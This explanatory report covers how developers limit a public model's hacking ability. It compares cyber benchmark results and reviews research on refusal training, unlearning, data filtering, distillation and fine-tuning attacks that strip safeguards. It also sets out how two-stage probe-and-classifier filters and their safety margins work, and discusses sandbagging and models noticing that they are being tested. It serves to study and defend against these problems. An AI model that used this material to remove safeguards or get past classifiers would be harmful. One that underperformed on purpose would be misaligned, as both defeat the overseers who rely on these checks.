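The comparison would need repeated runs, because training involves chance and a gap of one or two points could appear even if the developer treated both versions alike. Testers would also have to try equally hard to get good results from both, given how much Opus 4.6 gained from a change in settings. They would have to distinguish inability from refusal too, for instance by testing helpful-only versions.

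The cost of comparing the model with and without the reduction depends on when Anthropic intervened. If it made the change late in training, it could repeat only that last part. If it filtered the pretraining data, a full comparison would mean training a very expensive model twice, so comparing two smaller models would be more realistic. Anthropic also saves snapshots of its models during training. If the reduction was a separate step, testing the snapshots from just before and after it would be informative, although less so than a full comparison if other training took place in between.

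Anthropic could publish the two sets of scores without revealing its method. It has published neither such a comparison nor an estimate of the effect, so outsiders can't tell whether the training weakened the model or whether the model would have scored much the same without it.

The same gap affects Opus 5. The right comparison is with a copy trained on cyber tasks, which would show how much hacking ability Anthropic gave up by leaving those tasks out of Opus 5's training.

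### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 provides better evidence that a public model can be nearly as good as a restricted one in general but weaker at taking full control of software. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on many general tests, beat it on some and was comparable at AI research. It was also nearly as good at finding flaws, crashing 79.4% of the OSS-Fuzz targets compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. But it gained full control of only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

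The Firefox results show the same pattern. Opus 5 reached at least partial control in 218 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 225. Mythos 5 turned 221 of these into full exploits. Opus 5 did so in 131 of its 218 (60%), and Opus 4.8 in only 22 of 172. Because the test supplies the crashes, it compares early and late stages of exploitation. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence of how well the models find flaws, although Anthropic cites the Firefox test as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them.

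On other tests, the exploitation gap was smaller. Across 410 ExploitBench runs each, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Opus 4.8 produced two. ExploitGym, a test by university researchers with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, measures whether models can exploit 869 known flaws in programs, browsers and the Linux operating system. thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours for each flaw but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 apparently makes better use of extra time, which matters because a determined attacker can wait. The scoring was odd, however, in that each model also judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

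Opus 5 also scored lower than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, a private test by the security company Irregular. In this test, a model must plan an attack over several dependent stages, recover from mistakes and deal with simulated staff and monitoring. Opus 5 completed 33.7% of nine challenges on average, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8.

General weakness can't easily explain these gaps, since Opus 5 had roughly caught up with Mythos 5 in other areas. The decision not to train on cyber tasks can't explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, which had no explicit hacking training either. Mythos Preview still took full control of 12 OSS-Fuzz targets and completed more Firefox exploits than Opus 5. Model size might explain that gap. In April, thezvi attributed Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's usual trend to its larger size. If long, inventive exploits depend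 more on size than ordinary programming does, a smaller model would be worse at them whatever its developer left out of its training.

### Opus 5 on simulated networks

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute gave much less support to the idea that Opus 5 is a weaker attacker. The institute had called Mythos Preview a step up on attacks with many stages, and it found early versions of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at such attacks. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

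Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos 5. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, but there is no sign that Opus 5 is weaker on this test. No model has finished the attack on Doing Life, a newer network with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic protections. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any model before it, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, where it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

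The institute therefore judged that all three models could attack small, weakly secured business networks from the inside, as it had earlier concluded about Mythos Preview. As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the simulated networks.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the simulated networks test different skills. The networks have common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. Finding these and combining them in the right order takes persistence and planning more than the ability to invent a new browser exploit. Opus 5 is strong at this kind of long, independent work. A public model that writes exploits less reliably may therefore give less help to someone attacking a modern browser but almost as much to someone attacking a poorly maintained office network, which far more people are capable of doing.

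### Whether hacking ability can stay down while coding improves

Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 within 14 weeks, and hacking scores rose from each model to the next. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all its general tests. Opus 4.8 also reproduced about five percentage points more of the CyberGym flaws, and its full Firefox exploits rose from three to 22. The exception was OSS-Fuzz, where Anthropic judged the two models about equal, though Opus 4.7's best results were stronger, reaching the second-highest grade on three targets. Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks, and its full Firefox exploits rose to 131.

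Hacking scores stayed level only at the release of Opus 4.7, the one model for which Anthropic reported actively reducing hacking ability. The reduction may have held scores down in April, and Anthropic may then have dropped it, letting them catch up in Opus 4.8. Or Opus 4.7 may just have been a modest upgrade. Without the missing comparison, either explanation fits the scores.

Leaving cyber tasks out of training doesn't by itself keep hacking ability down as coding ability rises, since Opus 5 got much better at hacking without them. Leaving them out may slow the rise in hacking ability, and Opus 5 stayed behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. But staying behind a restricted model doesn't limit what the public model can do if the restricted model keeps improving. By July, 15 weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Opus 5 was slightly ahead of it on ExploitBench and at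 causing crashes on OSS-Fuzz, and finished The Last Ones at least as often.

Actively reducing a model's hacking ability might work better, but the reduction would have to grow with every release. Each improvement in reading code, tracking down errors and working for hours without help also improves hacking, so a developer who wants to keep hacking ability constant must remove more of it each time. The developer would also have to preserve the model's ability to recognise dangerous code, which customers need to make their software secure.

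Anthropic did not rely on the training to make Opus 5 safe. The model approached Mythos 5 in some respects, so Anthropic applied almost the same blocking filters for ordinary users as it did on Fable 5, with an exception for finding flaws in source code.

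## Does safety training remove an ability or only the willingness to use it?

Safety training mostly changes what a model is willing to do. The knowledge and skill usually stay in the weights, and a small amount of further training can bring them back. Unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge, has often only hidden it. Data filtering has the best record, because developers leave dangerous material out of the training data and the model never learns it. But researchers have tested filtering mostly on biology and medicine, with models much smaller than the ones Anthropic sells, and material about hacking may be harder to leave out of the training data.

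### How to test for a hidden ability

A model still has an ability if it can do the task once its developer removes whatever makes it refuse or underperform. The developer can test this by giving the same task to a helpful-only version, the internal copy without safeguards, or by training the finished model a little further and checking whether its performance returns. Success on either test is enough to show that safety training did not remove the ability.

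The first check can also show that a model has little ability to do what it refuses to do. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version performed well below the level needed for such a campaign.

The second check is harder to interpret because any model can learn a subject with enough training. Testers have to distinguish between a model recovering an old ability and learning a new one. They can do this by giving the same extra training to a model that was never trained on the material. If the safety-trained model improves much faster, it had kept some of the old ability.

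Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and then asked it about the remaining fifth. Knowing the date of one historical event doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers. If the model answered correctly, the information must still have been in its weights.

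Under their definition, unlearning removes a fact completely only if the resulting weights reveal nothing about it. Formally, this requires *I(U(θ), Y)* = 0, where *U(θ)* is the model's weights after unlearning, *Y* is the answer to a question, such as the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights would have looked no different if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A high score on the held-back questions proves that the information survived, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone, since unlearning could hide each fact separately and retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest.

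### Refusal training

Developers teach a pretrained model to refuse by training it on harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. This training doesn't require the model to forget how to do what it declines to do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such late training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that further training could undo a model's safety training even when the person doing it meant no harm. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident. People also remove safeguards deliberately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are now thousands of text models modified specifically for this purpose.

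OpenAI gave one of the clearest demonstrations in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an internal copy further, rewarding it for complying. The copy's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its score on a difficult science test held up. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score measured its willingness rather than its knowledge. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the human experts.

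Refusals that would be easy to train away can still be useful, because an ordinary user of Fable 5 has no weights to retrain and has to find a jailbreak instead. Someone who stole the weights could soon remove the refusals. Some developers also sell a service that lets customers train a model further without seeing its weights, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers in several studies used such services to break safeguards.

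### Unlearning

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because it tries to remove the knowledge itself. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on harmless text, because otherwise the model may get worse at everything.

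These methods work well as long as nobody tries to reverse them. Deeb and Roger applied three of them to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, and limited the damage to its other knowledge to about 5%. They then retrained it on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, it reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The 88% includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it somewhat overstates the recovery, but most of the information had clearly survived. Information could survive even when the researchers used RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on subjects it was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

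The unlearning methods worked better on facts the model had learned recently. When the researchers taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Knowledge from a late round of training may be easier to remove because it is more superficial. A developer who tests unlearning on newly taught facts could therefore get an encouraging result that would not hold for knowledge from pretraining, the source of most dangerous knowledge.

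Two years later, results had not improved much. Casper and colleagues report that leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Developers of more resistant methods often report that these withstand such training on thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attacked methods of this kind, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually covers several examples.

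*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the knowledge comes back. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same, even on Korean. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but when both models were then trained on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

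They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the English-only one. This new model was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The researchers concluded that imitation passes on a model's behavior but not its hidden abilities. In the method they based on this finding, a developer suppresses an ability with ordinary unlearning and then trains a fresh model to copy the result. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In these experiments, the copies resisted relearning far better than the unlearned originals, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

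Training a fresh model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. The damaged weights are *(1 − α)θ + αβN*, where *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, *α* is the share of the old weights to replace and *β* is the strength of the noise. The old model is intact when *α* is 0 and entirely replaced by noise when both *α* and *β* are 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one until its useful abilities return. A higher *α* makes the unlearned ability harder to recover, but the repair then takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

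Those results came from small models and simple subjects such as Korean and multiplication. On Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the method slowed the return of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could afford much more repair, but it is not yet clear whether that would prevent the drop.

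### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some of the models on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

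They began with an automatically generated list of technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones, which nearly halved the number removed in that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

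The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% just by choosing the longest answer every time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but they showed no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

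The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject.

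Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. Good training material may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The harm is limited because a person who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. The researchers also point out that a company that keeps its weights private could train one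 model without the dangerous knowledge and give only trusted users a version connected to a library of sensitive material. The restricted and public models would share the same weights, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, but a jailbreak of the public version would not reveal the missing knowledge.

Filtering works better for some things than for others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, because a model can only learn precise facts from the relatively few documents that contain them, but it can be rude or obliging without any particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

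### Larger models and better filters

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect changes with model size. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because models this small show little dangerous ability. Rathi works at Anthropic, and the paper is among the most relevant research connected with the company, but it doesn't show what Anthropic did to Opus 4.7.

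They hid individual words and word fragments instead of discarding whole documents, so the model could still learn from the harmless parts of documents that mentioned medicine only briefly. The largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although some people had worried that a model ignorant of medicine would not recognise what it should refuse.

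Every filter makes mistakes, and a large model might learn a lot from a few dangerous documents that get through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to reduce the harm from such mistakes by confining what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network. They let text labelled as belonging to the subject change only a small group of reserved weights, then set those weights to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also tended to change mainly those weights, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from it. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

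This method could produce both the restricted model and the safer one from a single training run, as Shilov and colleagues suggest. The developer would give vetted users the complete model and everyone else a copy with the reserved part deleted. The main drawback Shilov and colleagues measured was about 6% slower learning of general knowledge, in a model with only 254 million parameters.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. It removed medical documents from the training data but used some of them at regular intervals throughout pretraining to make the model worse at medicine. The table shows how much text on the removed subject each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

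| Study | Parameters | Unlearning after pretraining | Filtering whole documents | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | 13 million tokens | 85–92 million tokens | 92 million tokens (reserved weights) |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.15 million tokens (on top of filtering) | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens (suppression) |

The figures are only comparable within each row. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages and tested them on medical research papers. A model can get better at predicting research papers by picking up their style before it has learned much medicine, which probably explains why filtering seemed to fail so quickly in their tests. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for both training and testing, so their models had already learned the style. O'Brien and colleagues tested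 their models with factual questions, which are a better measure of what an attacker would want.

Suppression helped more in larger models. Recovering the knowledge took three times as much retraining as with filtering alone at the smallest size, and 20 times as much at the largest. But two million tokens of retraining data is roughly the text of 20 novels, which any serious attacker could easily collect. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over word-level filtering was also gone by the end of the longest attacks. The result is a good reason to try suppression on bigger models, but it doesn't show that the knowledge couldn't be recovered.

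### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only changes to the model itself can protect against misuse, and retraining can weaken those too. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can switch off a filter that comes with it. The developer can't see what people ask, suspend an account or withdraw a copy after discovering a problem. Casper and colleagues mention that people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month.

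Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods, first to remove refusals and then to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking. This was a much better test than counting refusals in the version OpenAI meant to publish.

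The extra training considerably improved gpt-oss's performance in biology, but it still scored below o3, an OpenAI model available at the time, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. gpt-oss and o3 performed about equally on average across four further tests, which the outside organisation SecureBio helped to run.

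OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 practice hacking challenges, with little effect. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance. Without hints, both gpt-oss and o3 failed every attempt to attack a simulated network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level of risk in either field.

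OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little risk beyond what already existed from other models. On most of the biology tests, another downloadable model scored about as well. OpenAI had not given those other models the same extra training, so they may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the argument has a weakness, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

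The gpt-oss results also show that data filtering can do less than hoped. OpenAI had filtered harmful material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In its biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Half of a very large collection may still contain nearly everything a model needs, so the result is better evidence about halving the data than about removing a subject thoroughly, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do. OpenAI also didn't test whether an attacker could make the model more dangerous by training it on the documents that had been filtered out, a possibility that Wallace and colleagues list.

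Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading downloadable model whose developer had run such a test before release and published the results. The hacking results are now mainly of historical interest because AI models have become much better at hacking. The method is still useful, and developers could apply it to models with private weights to estimate what someone who stole the weights would gain.

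### Why hacking may be harder to remove

Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised, so a developer can identify documents about it and leave them out of the training data. The model can still learn to write letters, solve equations and repair software. Hacking mostly uses ordinary programming skills, which appear throughout the programming material in the training data. Removing enough of that material to make a model bad at hacking could also make it bad at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

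Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how well filtering would work when harmful and useful abilities are closely connected, as with hacking and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the view that hacking skill comes from general ability. The model never refused in the hacking tests, so training had no unwillingness to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Training on hacking challenges hardly helped because the model needed to get better at long, independent work of any kind. Mythos Preview and Opus 5 also support this view, because they became strong hackers without any training aimed at hacking.

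Another problem is that a model can use information from the prompt. Even if a developer removed every description of known attacks from the training data, a model that was good at programming could still work out an attack by reading about a flaw online or studying the patch that repairs it. Looking things up this way is a normal part of programming, so a developer could hardly prevent it without making the model less useful.

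There is also some evidence that hacking ability could be at least partly separable. When Lee and colleagues combined unlearning with distillation, cybersecurity knowledge returned more slowly, as did biology knowledge. However, they measured it with multiple-choice questions, and a model that fails questions about attack methods could still find a flaw by reading code.

The experiments on medicine are also mildly encouraging, because most of the damage stayed within medicine, as intended, and only some spread to biology, which overlaps with it a great deal. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the measure of error rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones. Exploit writing may be related to programming in the same way. Taking control of a modern browser requires specialised techniques that most programmers never learn, and which probably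 appear in fairly few documents. Opus 5's results would fit this idea, since it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them.

A developer could therefore try to preserve a model's general programming and flaw-finding skills while filtering advanced exploit techniques out of its training data. It could also try to confine those techniques to a specific set of weights and delete those weights from the public version. None of the experiments described here tested either method on a model that was good at programming. Even if one worked at first, a sufficiently capable model might reinvent the missing techniques, since people invented them in the first place.

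It would also be hard to confirm that the ability was gone. Deeb and Roger's method for facts depends on dividing them into unrelated pieces. They note that this would be difficult for a skill such as coding, because practising one part improves the others. If a model became good at hacking after a little retraining, testers would not know whether it had recovered an old skill or had learned a new one quickly because it could already program well. This may not matter much to a developer worried about misuse, since an attacker could use the skill either way.

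### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have learned during training that a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions, or it might give a poor answer instead of refusing openly. Testers could then mistake unwillingness for inability. This would be a serious problem for a policy of releasing weaker models, since the developer would rely on low scores to show that the public version was safe.

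A model can't underperform only in tests unless it suspects that it is being tested, and some models do suspect this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were aware of being evaluated, or reasoned about how they would be graded, at significant rates. The models didn't always mention this in their written reasoning, so testers can't rule out deliberate underperformance just by reading what a model writes.

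System cards describe several checks. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots from training and considers the trend as well as the final score. If a model's hacking scores suddenly fell while its programming scores kept rising, that would be a reason to investigate.

Anthropic also had outside evaluators test Mythos 5. Each evaluator tested a version trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both. A large gap in performance between the two versions would show that the training had made the model less willing to perform. The comparison would not reveal whether the model held back in both versions.

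Anthropic also monitors how its models behave in everyday work inside the company, and reports that it found no sandbagging by Opus 5. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but this monitoring could easily miss a model that hid its ability well. The same system card has a chapter on how reliable Anthropic's assessment is, which covers possible sandbagging on dangerous tasks and includes analyses of the model's internal activity. Such analyses could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even when it writes nothing about it.

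Further training tests more directly whether a model still has an ability. If the model has the ability but isn't using it, rewarding success should raise its score quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few training examples were enough to bring out abilities that a model had not been showing. OpenAI, for a different purpose, rewarded gpt-oss for solving hacking challenges. The model's results barely improved, which suggests that it was already performing as well as it could.

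Sandbagging probably doesn't explain Opus 5's lower exploit scores. The model did very well on other tests that were just as obviously about hacking, including the simulated company network, and it would be strange for it to hold back only at the last stage of a browser exploit. Anthropic could check by briefly training a copy of Opus 5 to write exploits. If the copy quickly matched Mythos 5, the public model would have been much closer to the restricted one than its scores suggested, whatever caused the original gap.

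## Putting filters around a shared model

Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5. Anthropic left the dangerous abilities in those weights and relied on classifiers to control when people can use them. This let the company offer the public its strongest programming model without first separating programming skill from hacking skill, but the classifiers also interrupt many people who mean no harm.

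### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw. As the model processes the request, it computes many numbers, called internal activations, that reflect what the text is about. A small detector called a probe checks these numbers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic reports that the probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic. This takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

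When the probe flags a conversation, the conversation goes to a classifier, which costs more to run but only examines flagged conversations. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. If the probe flags nothing, or the combined result clears the conversation, Fable 5 answers as usual.

The checks continue as the model works, which matters because an attack can begin with innocent steps such as reading code. To train the classifier, Anthropic started with examples of harmful conversations about hacking, then added imitations of the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

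When a filter blocks a request in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. Companies that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface get no substitute answer by default. According to Anthropic, their software receives a refusal with a category that explains it, and they can switch on Anthropic's fallback or write their own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that these customers still have to configure the fallback themselves.

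Content the user didn't write can also trigger the filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the filters on Opus 5, which have the same two-stage design, check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. An engineer who asks an ordinary question about a project could get a fallback because one of the project's files contains attack code.

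### Where the method comes from

Anthropic modelled these filters on its Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in 2025 to stop people from using Claude to make chemical and other weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules for what to block and what to allow. Anthropic has a language model generate many examples of both and trains the classifiers on them. To change the policy, it can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

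In Anthropic's automated test of the 2025 version, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, introduced the two-stage design, in which the first stage uses little computing and screens everything, while the second uses more and sees only suspicious cases. It needed about one-fortieth of the computing of a classifier that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the newer system as more reliable and much cheaper.

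Those results came from filters for a narrow subject that few customers raise. Hacking overlaps with programmers' everyday work, so an equally accurate filter for it will interrupt far more people.

### Four categories of hacking request

When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, Anthropic published the rules that its cyber classifiers are meant to follow. The rules divide requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

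| Category | Example | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach online | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that somebody has already identified | Allow |

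The prohibited category includes some things that defenders do regularly. For example, a security team may try to evade its own antivirus software to see whether an intruder could. Anthropic prohibits this because the technique is common in real attacks and helps attackers more than defenders. Studying how malware works, however, counts as benign.

High-risk dual use is the hardest category to handle fairly. It covers most of the work of penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission and report the weaknesses. A tester and a criminal may type the same request, and neither the classifier nor the model can check who has permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for the public and offers vetted professionals a separate route to access.

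Anthropic originally split the search for flaws into two categories. Fable 5 was supposed to help find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not those that only top experts could. This made sense because blocking a search that any other model would perform hurts defenders without stopping attackers. But the rule is awkward to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so the classifier has to estimate the difficulty from the request. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

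The cyber classifiers don't cover everything that might sound like hacking. Anthropic excludes ordinary fraud, cheating in games and the automated collection of web pages, although other classifiers block some of these.

### The safety margin

A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so its developer has to choose which kind of mistake to make more often. The classifier can be thought of as scoring how dangerous each request looks and blocking everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the developer chooses to block to miss fewer dangerous ones.

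Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request had to look clearly safe to get through. The margin included much of the low-risk category and some benign work, so customers faced stricter limits than the intended rules set.

The margin also gives some protection against small failures. A user who finds a wording that gets slightly past the cutoff mostly gets answers to harmless requests that the classifier had been blocking as a precaution. To get a working exploit, the user has to get much further past the cutoff. Counting successful jailbreaks without checking what each one unlocked would therefore make a classifier with a wide margin look weaker than it is.

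### What the false alarms cost

The fallback rate of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported at launch sounds low, but almost all of those sessions probably belonged to people with no harmful purpose. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious sessions that the filters catch, and *f* the share of all sessions in which the filters trigger. The share of triggers that catch a malicious user is then

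*rp / f*.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the filters trigger in 5% of sessions. In 10,000 sessions, the filters would trigger 500 times. Even if they caught the one malicious session, the other 499 triggers would affect innocent people. The malicious share is invented for this example, but even if one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 49 in 50 triggers would still affect innocent people.

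Some of these triggers are correct under the rules. When an honest penetration tester asks for an exploit and gets Opus 4.8, the classifier has worked as Anthropic designed it to. A false positive is a request that triggers the classifier even though the rules allow it, such as one for help with a firewall. A better classifier can reduce false positives, but helping the penetration tester requires changing the rules or finding a way to check who is asking.

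This arithmetic is also why a fallback makes more sense than a harsh response. If Anthropic suspended every account that triggered a filter, it would punish hundreds of innocent customers for each attacker. With the fallback, most of those customers simply get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic can use a wide safety margin because each false alarm does fairly little harm.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the trade on similar grounds. Customers were never going to get Mythos 5 without filters, he argues, so they should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Someone who finds it annoying to be sent to Opus 5% of the time could otherwise have used Opus all the time. He still wants Anthropic to bring the rate down to 1% and then to 0.1%.

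This is a good defence of releasing Fable 5 in June, but the 5% average doesn't show how much fallbacks vary between users. A novelist may never see one, while a security engineer or a biologist may see one in most sessions. For them, Fable 5 was often just a more expensive way to use Opus 4.8. People who defend software were among those Anthropic most wanted to help, but their work looks more like an attack than almost anyone else's.

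Anthropic's usual measure of excessive caution doesn't capture this drawback. In its June tests, Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when used through the programming interface without extra instructions. The test counts requests that the model declined, so a request answered by Opus 4.8 would not count as a refusal. The session figure is more useful for judging the filters, but it doesn't show how many interruptions were mistakes.

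The filters also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to study. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully because it refused some of their test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. When questions went to Opus 4.8, the score reflected a mixture of the two models. Some evaluators also held back their private questions because Anthropic had begun to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the records to identify false positives and to find attacks spread over many requests, which a check of any single conversation could miss.

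### Why biology was blocked more broadly

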